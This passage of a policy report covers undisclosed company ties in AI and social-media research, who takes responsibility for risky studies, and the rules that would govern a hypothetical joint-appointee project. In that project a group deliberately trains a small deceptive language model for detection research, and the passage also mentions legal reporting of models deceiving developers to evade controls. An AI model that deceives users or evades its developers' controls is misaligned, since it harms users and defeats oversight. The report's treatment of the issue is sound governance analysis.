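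These percentages are much lower than the counts of company authors, partly because a company that employs an author need not also appear in the acknowledgements. They are also minimums, because the database took its funding information mainly from acknowledgements, so it would miss any grant not mentioned there, and it did not cover NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, studied papers from three conferences, including NeurIPS, between 2015 and 2019. They found company names in the acknowledgements of 15% to 20% of papers by purely academic teams. But they searched for any mention of a company, and some authors may only have been thanking a company employee for comments.

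### Ties that papers leave out

Hagendorff and Meding also searched all 10,772 papers in their sample for conflict-of-interest statements and found three. The conferences did not require such statements, so the authors were mostly following the custom of their field. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the main language processing conferences do not require them either, although the field's journals do. They suggest adding a box for declaring interests to the conference submission form.

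According to Tech Transparency Project's *From the Data*, Google had in some way funded 330 papers on policy questions that affected its business between 2005 and 2017, and in nearly two-thirds of cases the authors did not disclose it. The project is a campaign group, and it defined funding broadly. Only 54% of the cases involved direct funding. In the rest, the academics belonged to an institution that had received money from Google. Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update* acknowledges that some of them objected to being included. The group replied that leaving them out would give an incomplete picture of Google's influence. That may be so, but it is hard to blame a professor for not declaring a gift to another department.

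The most careful work on hidden ties concerns social media, where researchers also depend on companies for data about the products they study. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) searched *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and several of their sister journals for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned social media or a major platform. They then used overlaps in the papers' references to identify the core of the field, which left 295 papers by 1,210 authors.

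Next, the team looked up each author's history with four companies that own social media platforms: Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. For every year, they recorded whether the author had received money from one of the companies, worked for it or published with its employees. They used publication records and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand against another source.

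Finally, they applied each journal's time limit for reporting competing interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. A paper had a disclosable tie if at least one author had a connection within that period. The table compares the ties a reader could see with those the team found.

| Evidence of a tie | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| An author listed a company as employer | 8% |
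| The authors declared a competing interest | 13% |
| A tie was visible anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| The team found a disclosable tie | 49% |

More than half of the papers with ties did not reveal them. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie. The team found no clear improvement over time.

The 49% covers several kinds of tie, so it isn't the share of papers that companies paid for. The most common tie was earlier collaboration, followed by funding, and employment was rare. For example, a psychologist's study of Twitter in *Science* would count if the psychologist had written one paper with a Microsoft researcher four years earlier, even without ever receiving money from Microsoft. Some of the missing declarations probably reflect a different idea of what needs declaring, since many scientists wouldn't consider a former co-author a competing interest.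 But if that were the whole explanation, collaboration should have been more common among the undisclosed ties, and the mix of ties was similar in papers that disclosed a connection and papers that didn't.

Half the papers have ties although only 21% of the authors do, because a single author with a tie is enough to count the whole paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had collaborated with or received money from each company, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie.

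Some of these prominent scientists also edit other people's papers. The team identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had ties to the companies. Editors with a recent tie handled 35% of the papers, and none of the published papers mentioned the tie. In 11% of the cases where an editor had company ties, the editor had recently published with one of the authors. The team found no such case among editors without ties.

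Editors seem to have more ties than authors, 34% against 21%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. For editors, the team read CVs as well as public records, and the public records alone showed only 14% of the years in which an editor had company funding. Searching the authors' CVs might have narrowed or closed the gap. It would probably also have raised the 49%, though perhaps not by much, because many of the missing grants may have gone to people already known to have ties.

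Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 82 reviewers across 49 of the papers had agreed to be named. About 30% of them had ties recent enough to report. They may have told the editors privately, since journals don't normally publish what reviewers declare. Bak-Coleman and colleagues assumed that anonymous reviewers had ties at the same rate, and estimated that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a connection to a company. This is the study's weakest number because it depends on a small group of reviewers who chose to be named, and because it gives a reviewer's past collaboration the same weight as an author's salary.

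The team also sorted the papers into five topics by shared references. Papers on how people spread misinformation had more company ties than expected, while papers on platform dynamics had fewer. The other three topics, mental health, social networks and political behaviour, were close to the average. The pattern fits the suspicion that companies prefer research on users' mistakes to research on their own designs. But the study can't show whether companies changed what researchers studied or supported people who already worked on misinformation.

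The sample covers only a few prestigious journals, so the results may not hold for the specialist venues where most research appears. The team could not see gifts without conditions, shares, board seats or most consulting, so it probably missed some of the closest ties. It kept the data private because the records would identify individuals, so outsiders will find it hard to check how it coded particular authors. The team listed its own connections in unusual detail, including conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta.

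### Papers on AI safety

Nobody appears to have done a similar study of AI safety papers. The closest is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which examined papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, it classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

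These numbers can't show how common joint posts are. Strauss and colleagues gave each author one affiliation, so a professor who also worked for Google DeepMind would appear as one or the other. They noted "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups but did not pursue it, and their rule for affiliations would hide some of it. They also did not trace funding or undisclosed ties, so these records can't show even roughly what share of safety papers have an author with a recent company tie.

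The study is more useful for comparing the topics that companies and universities worked on. Safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%), after adjusting for each institution's share of the authors. The companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, while the universities paid more attention to what happens afterwards. The universities produced 53 papers on misinformation, spam and phishing, compared with 8 from the companies, a much wider gap than their larger total output would explain. On persuasion, flattery and addictive features, the universities produced 16 papers and the companies 6, about 0.4% of each group's total. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and would have missed any that used other words.

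The two groups may also study more similar things than their publications suggest. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself. Some methods make a model more capable as well as safer, so competitors would want them, and sometimes nobody wants to take the trouble to write a paper. A company might therefore know a lot about how its chatbot persuades people but publish nothing about it. University researchers can't easily fill the gap. According to Strauss and colleagues, partnerships that give academics access to company data typically restrict what they can see and require the company's approval before they publish.

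Counting ties in AI safety would not be especially difficult. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship across AI safety and AI ethics among 4,564 researchers with at least two papers each. Someone could check those names against employment records, grant announcements and CVs, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did for social media. The hardest part would be agreeing on what counts as a tie. Many people in the field have published with someone at a large AI company, so a definition that covers every past co-author might include nearly everyone.

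### Selection, access and influence

Papers with company ties attract more attention than others. In the social media sample, they had about twice the impact of independent papers, measured by citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. In the study by Gnewuch and Ruas, 12% of company-funded AI papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. This may be because companies choose the strongest researchers, give them data and computers that make better work possible, or use money and connections to promote work that suits the company.

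Selection probably explains most of the difference in citations. The gap in Yue's data is 202% between papers by different people, but 12% to 44% between papers by the same person in the same year, after adjusting for their teams. Two other studies are consistent with this. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry within a year than researchers ten years in with average citations. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that mixed teams of academics and company staff were the most likely to produce highly cited papers, but that this advantage disappeared after they adjusted for team size and field.

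Access to company resources probably explains much of the rest. Yue found that the citation gain was larger at companies that published more research, as we would expect if colleagues, computers and data were responsible. Liang and colleagues counted 25 record-setting AI models from company teams in 2022 and only 2 from academic teams. But academic papers combined ideas in more unusual ways, and adding academics to a company team did not raise its novelty to the academic level. Access can also give a company influence, because a researcher who needs its data has a reason to avoid questions that might end that access.

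Influence is harder to detect, partly because it doesn't require anyone to behave badly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose interests already suit it and then leaves them alone. Suppose 50 researchers study how a platform's users spread false stories, another 50 study how its design spreads them, and each researcher publishes one paper a year. If company grants allow everyone in the first group to publish two, that group's share of the papers rises from half to two-thirds. No one has changed their mind or hidden a result, and each paper may be sound. Declaring interests on every paper might affect readers, but it would not restore the balance.

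Influence can also enter through a study's design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical standards that Meta's researchers applied to favorable and unfavorable findings about its platforms. A paper on benefits to users' well-being accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there were no real effect. A later collaboration with academics on the 2020 election found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform. The probability of a result at least that large by chance was 1.5%, but the team corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested. The adjusted figure of 7.6% was too high to count as significant, though it would have passed the well-being paper's 10% threshold. Such a correction is normal good practice when a study tests many outcomes, so it isn't evidence that anyone was trying to hide an effect. Still, the comparison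 shows how much the verdict on a product can depend on a choice that few readers would notice.

The evidence on topics is consistent with company influence but doesn't establish it. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that company papers leaned towards advertising, recommendation systems and hardware, while academics did more on health and on the ethical and legal implications of AI. One would expect that difference from organisations with different jobs. A change in what academics study once they start working with companies would be stronger evidence, but the results conflict. Yue found that researchers' company papers covered different subjects from their other papers, while Yamauchi and Katsurai found no significant difference in content between collaborative papers and the rest at the two conferences they studied. Both studies used broad categories, and neither looked at whether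 the papers' conclusions favoured the companies. Researchers have long made such comparisons for drug studies, but there is no equivalent for AI safety.

Bosten and Kleinberg suggest following individual researchers before and after they join a company. In AI safety, a useful study of this kind would record each paper's subject and conclusions, for instance whether it reported a failure in the employer's model or only in a competitor's. It would also need a comparison group of similar researchers who stayed at their universities, because the field's interests have changed so quickly since 2022 that almost anyone's papers would look different a few years later.

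## What researchers say about who is responsible: interviews and surveys

Interviewers can ask people in the field whose job they think it is to judge whether a project is safe to run. Author lists don't record who made that judgment. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) asked 27 people who build AI systems what harm their work might do and whether dealing with it was up to them. The participants included employees of eight companies, four researchers from three universities and seven contributors to open-source projects. All but one were men. Widder was at a university, Carnegie Mellon, and Nafus was at a company, Intel.

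### Passing responsibility along the chain

The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought someone else should deal with it. Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that each engineer can work on one part without knowing the details of the rest. They argue that engineers come to treat harm the same way, as a matter for whoever works on another part.

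A university researcher had developed a general method for improving machine-learning models. His only worry about its uses was that people could abuse it, as they can any machine learning. An engineer who built translation demos from open-source components didn't take full responsibility for the components because others had written them, and he expected the next engineer to know about biased translations. In his view, "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". The technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients worked much closer to the users, but was relieved that there were programme managers between him and them.

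Some participants also didn't know who had the authority to decide. One, who was building a body scanner, felt that answering the company's ethics questionnaire would overstep his role because it covered the whole product and business. Another said that nobody had given him time to think about responsible AI. Several teams handed the paperwork to contractors.

A joint post could make it harder for a researcher to assume that the next engineer will catch a problem. Participants felt more control over harm the closer they worked to a particular use, and a professor with a joint post can invent a method at the university and apply it at the company. But this helps only with harms that the professor notices, and neither employer learns from it whether the other has approved the work.

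### Clients with power and practitioners with knowledge

Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, found a similar pattern in Australia, although their participants kept some responsibility for themselves. They interviewed 21 people, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. They asked about participants' projects, how fairness and ethics entered into the design, and ethical problems in the wider field. They deliberately left "ethics" undefined.

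The participants thought that laws, employers and clients set the limits, practitioners made the technical choices within those limits, and users and machines affected what happened afterwards. One private-sector participant said they would advise clients and refuse to do anything illegal for them, but "ultimately, it's up to the client".

Orr and Davis count the funders of academic research as clients. One academic welcomed the growing investment but said researchers had to look carefully at the conditions attached to corporate money and at where the results would end up. Even a professor with no company post may therefore feel that part of the decision belongs to the sponsor when a company funds the laboratory.

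The clients had the power to decide but often lacked the knowledge. Another private-sector participant said accountability never came up in discussions with clients because they didn't understand the algorithms well enough to raise it. Practitioners therefore made many choices that nobody above them could assess. In the website study, the company could forbid the test but might not know that the student's code ignores access restrictions. The student would know this but couldn't stop the release. Naming a decision owner in the contract would help only if that person also learned what the code does.

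Many of Orr and Davis's participants had worked in more than one sector, and some held posts in two at once. The interviews with this second group are probably the closest thing to interviews with joint appointees about responsibility. Orr and Davis did not report the group's answers separately, so we can't tell whether people with two employers pass on more responsibility than people with one.

### Beliefs and actions

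An earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), reached much the same conclusion. It found that developers, however responsible in other respects, placed the main responsibility on users. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists 20 ways in which organisations can leave nobody answerable for an AI system, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how responsibility becomes diluted across suppliers. Both cite Widder and Nafus on this point, so part of their evidence comes from the same 27 interviews.

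Interviews record people's beliefs about who is responsible, and those beliefs can be mistaken. One of Widder and Nafus's participants learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but had played no part in it. The executives had evidently taken responsibility, though interviewing the team a week earlier might have left the impression that nobody would.

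People can also have more power than their job gives them. A client asked one engineer's team to track the movements of garment workers, and the videos showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night. Nobody on the team formally refused, but they stopped the project by giving it a low priority until the client went away.

Neither Widder and Nafus nor Orr and Davis followed a project from one organisation to the next. The translation engineer expected whoever deployed the software to take responsibility for it, but the interviews can't show whether anyone did. His belief still matters because, in the volunteer's dilemma, people skip a review when they expect someone else to do it. Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he took to be a fact, not trying to excuse himself. That is arguably worse than an excuse, since someone making excuses may at least suspect that nobody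 has checked.

### Safety researchers and ethics review

Most of these participants worked on ordinary products. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. They asked how useful it is to study people directly, such as through experiments or interviews, and what prevents researchers from doing so. They did not ask who is responsible for risky decisions, but some of the answers are relevant to that question.

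The researchers valued studies of people more than their current practice reflected. The main obstacle to doing them was time, which the researchers rated 2.6 on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), followed by funding at 2.3. Ethics compliance averaged 1.0. It was a bigger obstacle for technical researchers (1.6) than for those who study AI's social effects (0.67), perhaps because technical researchers have less practice with ethics boards.

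One interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies of people and wanted to go back to computational benchmarks, which can be finished in a few months. Research of that kind usually falls outside the ethics board's remit. This is harmless if the benchmark runs on an isolated computer, but a study that runs an agent on public websites may go ahead without anyone's approval.

Bo and colleagues also report that a lack of formal ethics review in companies and non-profits makes it harder to study people there, especially when the research is high-risk. They attribute this to the only three interviewees from outside universities, two from non-profits and one from a company, which is too few to describe a sector. One of them, a policy manager at a non-profit, got around the problem by funding fellowships for university students, since universities could provide ethical oversight. This gives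 a study of people a clear reviewer, but it would not help with the website study, which a university board would turn away.

An academic who works on AI governance had similar advice for companies that do risky research: "I think they should be more academic." The same person cited Facebook's experiment on users' moods as an ethical failure. But Cornell researchers co-authored that study, so involving academics evidently isn't enough by itself to prevent such failures.

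### Joint posts and collaboration with industry

Researchers studying joint posts have mostly examined whether they bring universities and companies closer together. Mattia Cattaneo, Michele Meoli and Hugo Horta analysed answers that the European Commission collected from 7,773 European researchers between 2011 and 2013. About 16% held a second post in the public or private sector, and 53% collaborated with someone outside academia. Times Higher Education's *Dual appointments ‘fail to improve’ collaboration with industry* (2018) reported that those with a private-sector post were less likely to collaborate outside academia, while those with a public-sector post were more likely to.

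The typical academic with a private-sector post worked in medicine and did no teaching. Cattaneo and co-authors describe this group as "more independent" and "less engaged with the university". They also note that people with dual posts tended to have fixed-term contracts, which were associated with less outside collaboration. This does not prove that the posts reduced collaboration, because the people who took them may already have been less interested in collaborating.

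The Computing Research Association (CRA) takes a much more favourable view. Hall and colleagues' report on a CRA workshop lists dual appointments among the common solutions for bringing universities and companies together. This is based on panels, short talks and group discussions among professors, university administrators, and company researchers and executives. Many participants run such partnerships or benefit from them, and the workshop did not measure outcomes. One of the report's five recommendations is to establish ways of measuring what collaboration achieves.

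The two results can differ because they concern different people and different kinds of contact. A European medical researcher on a fixed-term contract is in a very different position from a tenured American computer scientist who spends half the week at Google. If the computer scientist writes three papers a year with Google colleagues and places two students there as interns, the university would call this close engagement with industry. In a survey, though, they might report no outside collaboration, since the Google researchers are colleagues. Cattaneo similarly suggested that academics with company posts have less interest in seeking company partners because they represent the business side themselves.

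Academics with company posts seemed less engaged with their universities, which is the more useful finding on who approves risky work. If this is also true in AI, a university may hear about a dangerous project late or not at all. But the data are more than a decade old and come largely from other fields, so they provide little more than a reason to investigate.

### A survey of joint appointees

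CRA has come closest to asking joint appointees directly who is responsible. *CRA-Industry Dual Appointment Community Survey* (Wright, 2024) invited computer scientists to fill in a short survey about their arrangements, benefits and concerns. A 2025 report drew on the answers and more than 20 interviews. According to the summary in CRA's *August CRN 2025* (2025), the report recommends writing down each side's expectations and responsibilities, reviewing the arrangement regularly, and perhaps limiting it to tenured professors. Those responsibilities could include approving risky experiments, but the summary mentions only matters such as workload, students, conflicts of interest and intellectual property. No published survey appears to ask joint appointees which employer's review they follow.

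A survey of joint appointees in AI could follow an example from medicine. In late 2006 and early 2007, researchers sent questionnaires about company ties to randomly chosen life scientists at the 50 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. Almost 2,100 of just over 2,900 eligible people replied, a response rate of about 70% (Medical Xpress, 2009). An AI survey could draw its sample from authors who list both a university and a company, as Yue did. It would also need universities' records of outside work, because many joint appointees leave the company off their university papers.

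The survey questions should be about a particular project, since people asked in general terms may just describe the official policy. Each respondent would consider their most recent project that could have harmed outsiders and report who at each employer had the duty to assess the danger, what that person knew about the project and whether they could have stopped it, and who would have taken the blame.

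Interviewers should also put the same questions separately to the university's senior research officer and the professor's manager at the company. UIDP counts both as stakeholders in a joint-employment agreement. If each names the other's institution, nobody was responsible for the decision, whatever the professor believed, but if each names their own, the project may have had two reviewers who didn't know about each other.

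The survey could also include a small experiment. Everyone would read about the website study and say who must approve it. Half would read that the professor works only for the university, and half that the professor also works for the company. If 40% of the first group and 60% of the second couldn't name anyone, the second employer would account for the extra 20 percentage points. Without the first group, researchers could easily blame joint posts for confusion that exists throughout the field.

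Honest answers would be hard to get. Orr and Davis's participants were often reluctant to discuss their systems, partly because of legal restrictions and partly because they feared professional repercussions. The survey team would need to know who everyone is to match a professor's answers with those of two employers, and some companies would probably refuse to take part. People whose projects went wrong would have the most reason to stay silent. Even people who answered honestly might remember an approval that never happened, so the team should ask to see the approval email or form.

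## Who must approve a risky AI study: what the written rules say

Some joint appointees could run a risky AI study without any rule requiring an approval form. In one invented example, a professor spends 80% of the week at an AI company and 20% at a university. The professor's group trains a small language model to deceive its users, to study how to detect deception. The company supplies the computing power and pays the other costs, and a doctoral student at the university does the work. The group wants to release the model's weights with its paper.

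The model could hurt outsiders if it leaks during the work or if the group releases it. Somebody should therefore decide whether the group may train the model and whether the group may release it.

### Permission to train the model

In the United States, ethics boards get their power to stop a study from the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human subjects. Guidance issued in 2008 by HHS, the US health department, defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains data by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. The revised rule now in force words the definition differently but still includes both cases. The student obtains data only from a model, so the study has no human subjects and the board has no authority over it.

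The people the model might deceive after release aren't subjects either, because the group never collects data about them. Even in a study with participants, the Common Rule directs boards to disregard possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board that declines to review the deception study is therefore applying the rule correctly.

University policies on outside work do apply, because the professor has a second employer. They typically require a department chair or dean to approve the job in advance, considering hours, conflicts of interest and who owns the results. The chair can refuse, but decides only once, perhaps years before the student trains anything, and the professor doesn't have to ask again for each new experiment. The policies don't cover the student, who has no outside job.

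The company may have a safety framework, its own policy on catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Anthropic's described in detail something like a chief risk officer, while Microsoft's and Cohere's only mentioned a related role. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice. However, these frameworks aren't meant for a small model built for one paper, and even Anthropic's risk executive would probably have no duty to review it.

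California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also concerns only the largest models. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which has no exemption for universities. Its duties fall on developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A standard estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, this gives:

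6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 operations

The computing threshold is more than 800,000 times higher. The heaviest duties also apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, but many research universities take in more than that, so they are exempt because of the computing threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) uses the same computing threshold. Unlike California's law, the Act exempts academic research, but New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) limits the exemption to accredited colleges and universities "in New York state". A university in Boston would have to rely on falling below the computing threshold. The exemption doesn't mention companies that work with a university.

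A developer that crossed the threshold still wouldn't need outside approval for a particular experiment in either state. Developers must publish information about their models and report serious incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York will add a register of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman). If the company hopes to build the group's lie detector into a product, the purpose may no longer be purely scientific. But a separate exemption covers product research until the product goes on the market or into use (AI Act Explorer, *Recital 25*), so the training is probably exempt either way.

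### Permission to release the weights

The European exemption may end when the group uploads the model. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that publishing a model can count as placing it on the EU market, even if the download is free and the researchers work outside Europe. Under the Act, a model is placed on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university could reply that sharing a model with other scientists isn't commercial. Wernick and Meding read "commercial activity" more broadly, partly because the Act also covers public bodies. There is no case law on this question. A group that uses an AI company's computers, and whose leader works at the company four days a week, would probably find it harder than most to argue that its release is non-commercial.

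Even if the Act applied, the group would probably have few duties under it. Its demanding rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and general-purpose models. The Act also bans certain manipulative systems. A small model that lies in laboratory tests probably fits none of these categories. If it did, the provider (roughly, whoever develops the model and puts it on the market) would have to manage and document the risks, and in most cases would judge its own compliance. In a joint project, it might be unclear whether the provider was the university, the company or both.

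Wernick and Meding suggest that researchers could reduce their legal exposure by publishing only a model's weights, because the high-risk duties apply to complete systems and an online demonstration could count as one. This gives researchers a reason to choose the less safe option, since they can switch off a demonstration but can't recall published weights.

The last people who might object are the organisers of the conference where the group submits its paper. According to Wernick and Meding, the research ethics rules of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) require compliance with the AI Act. The organisers can reject the paper, but by then the student has trained the model and may already have uploaded it. NeurIPS, another leading conference, encourages authors to publish their models and code, so a group may feel that withholding the weights will count against it.

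| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Gap in the deception study |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Common Rule | Human subjects and federal support | Ethics board, which can refuse the study | No human subjects and no federal money |
| University outside-work policy | A paid job elsewhere | Chair or dean, who can refuse the job | No review of individual experiments |
| Company safety framework | Catastrophic risk from the company's most advanced models | Often unclear | Model too small |
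| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | The developer, under its own framework | Model too small |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 training operations | The developer, under its own framework | Model too small, and academic research in the state is exempt |
| EU AI Act | Putting a regulated kind of AI on the market or into use | Usually the provider, judging its own compliance | Training is probably exempt, and the model is probably not a regulated kind |
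| ICML ethics rules | Submitting a paper | Organisers, who can reject the paper | Review comes after the experiment |

The manager who allocates the company's computers could still turn down the request, and the dean could order the student to stop. But neither has a duty to assess the danger, and the manager is probably thinking about cost, so the professor decides by default.

### Adding human participants

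Suppose the group recruits 200 volunteers to chat with the model and guess when it is lying. The student now interacts with living people and collects data about them, so the study has human subjects. The Common Rule still doesn't apply if only the company pays, but many universities send all research on people to their ethics board, whoever funds it.

The board can then refuse the chats or require changes, such as telling volunteers afterwards which answers were false. It has no duty to consider what strangers might do with the weights. The group could easily believe that the board had approved the whole project, when it had approved only the part with volunteers. The student and the company might then be less likely to ask about the release than if no board had been involved.

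### Adding public money

If HHS pays for the study with volunteers, the Common Rule applies in full, and each institution must work out whether it is "engaged" in the research. In general, an institution is engaged if its employees or agents do any of the following for the project:

- obtain data about the subjects by intervening or interacting with them
- obtain identifiable private information about them
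- obtain their informed consent

An engaged institution must promise the government that it will follow the rules and certify that an ethics board has approved the study. Students count as agents of their university, so the university is engaged as soon as a student starts talking to volunteers. An institution that receives the grant directly from HHS is engaged even if another institution's staff do all the work with the volunteers.

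Whether the company is engaged in the research depends on what its staff do. If it only supplies computing power and its staff see no identifiable data, it is probably not engaged. OHRP's *Institutional Oversight of Human Research*, a training document from the HHS office that oversees these rules, explains that no ethics board then has to review the company's part. If a company engineer reads transcripts that identify the volunteers and becomes a co-author of the paper, the company would normally be engaged. HHS makes an exception for people who only provide a service, but not if their work merits publication credit. When two US institutions are engaged in the same study, the revised rule normally requires them to rely on a single board.

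It is harder to tell which employer the professor represents. HHS counts people as an institution's agents if they act on its behalf, exercise its authority or perform activities it has assigned. The answer therefore depends on the professor's role in this project, and the 80/20 split of their week doesn't settle it. This uncertainty can't leave the study without a reviewer, though, because HHS requires at least one institution to be engaged in every study the rules cover. The university and the company can't both be right to disclaim responsibility. None of the other rules in the table has a comparable safeguard against each institution leaving the decision to the other.

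Public funding imposes far fewer requirements when a study has no volunteers. A grant from the US Public Health Service requires the university to review the professor's financial interests for possible bias, but this rule doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether the model is safe to build or release.

### Using the company's own model

The student might instead train the company's flagship model, rather than a small one, to deceive. SB 53 applies to the company if the model's original training took more than 10^26 operations. California counts the original training together with any later changes the developer makes, so the model doesn't count as a new, small one after a few days of extra training.

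If the company's revenue exceeds $500 million, its safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its frontier models. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. It can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. These rules move the decision to the company but don't specify who there must make it. If the framework doesn't either, the professor may still not know whom to ask.

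Two exceptions in SB 53 are useful to safety researchers. Giving the university access to the model doesn't count as deploying it if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The company also doesn't have to report the model deceiving it to get around its controls if this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without the second exception, the company might have to report a successful deception experiment to the state as an emergency. It must still report injuries and deaths that meet the law's other criteria. Releasing the weights to the public would count as deployment, and the company would have to publish a report on the model, including a summary of its risk assessments, by the time of release.

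The student, who knows most about what the model does, may have the least protection for objecting under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The professor might qualify through the company post, but a student employed only by the university would not. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster.

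### Testing on live websites

Suppose the group instead uses its small model to run an agent on public websites, as in the website study. The danger to outsiders is more immediate, but the change adds almost no reviewers.

The website owners aren't human subjects unless the group collects data about them as people. The ethics board may have authority if the agent messages a shopkeeper and the student analyses how the shopkeeper responds. The board probably has no authority if the agent crashes the shop's site by filling in its order form a thousand times, even though that does more harm.

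In Europe, the exemption for product research doesn't cover testing high-risk systems in the real world. Wernick and Meding explain that developers must either meet the Act's conditions, which include a written testing plan, or use a regulatory sandbox, a testing programme that a public authority supervises. The Act also requires a national authority to approve the plan. That authority would be a real decision owner because it could refuse the test before it begins. But an agent that browses shopping sites probably isn't a high-risk system, so the group wouldn't need the authority's approval.

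SB 53 would not help the shop even if the agent ran on the company's flagship model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A crashed shop website falls far below that threshold. Nobody had to consider the shop in advance, though its owner might be able to sue.

### The case for leaving gaps

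Legislators left some of these gaps on purpose. Recital 25 of the AI Act gives respect for the freedom of science as a reason for the research exemption. If officials could refuse a study, they might refuse one that embarrassed the government or a powerful company. Safety researchers have a particular interest in this freedom because their results are often unwelcome.

Exemptions also protect small projects from rules designed for large companies. A doctoral student can't maintain a risk management system for years after a paper comes out. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Wernick and Meding warn that when the rules are unclear, university lawyers will, out of caution, discourage researchers from publishing even when publishing is legal.

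Most AI experiments harm nobody, so reviewing all of them would mainly obstruct safe ones. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 studies are dangerous, and a reviewer stops 80% of the dangerous studies and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones. Reviewing all 10,000 would stop 8 dangerous studies and about 500 safe ones, which few universities would accept.

However, this argument is much weaker against a review with a narrow trigger. Suppose only studies that release a deliberately harmful model or act on live systems need approval. If that picks out 500 of the 10,000 studies, including 8 of the 10 dangerous ones, the same reviewer would stop about 6 dangerous studies and 25 safe ones, or roughly 4 safe studies for each dangerous one. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them: review is far less wasteful when the trigger is good at finding dangerous projects.

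Model size is a weak trigger for legal rules. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which might require another law. A computing threshold is also unrelated to what an agent does on somebody else's website.

The type of institution is also a poor trigger, especially for joint posts, because a professor who works for both a university and a company can often choose where to do a project. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how companies could restructure their work to fit the AI Act's exemptions for scientific research and open-source software. Under an earlier version of the RAISE Act, anyone who acquired full rights to a frontier model would have become responsible for it, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. The definitions and exceptions in the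 current text do not include this partial safeguard.

Universities have also opposed rules that would hardly have affected their own research. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported that a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 on ads against the RAISE Act. The bill already exempted academic research, so academic freedom doesn't easily explain why universities joined the campaign.

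An exemption can instead depend on what researchers are doing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Its preamble says that testers may need to try to make a system produce such material to check that it can't, and allows for this where national law provides a defence. This applies whether the tester works at a university, a company or both.

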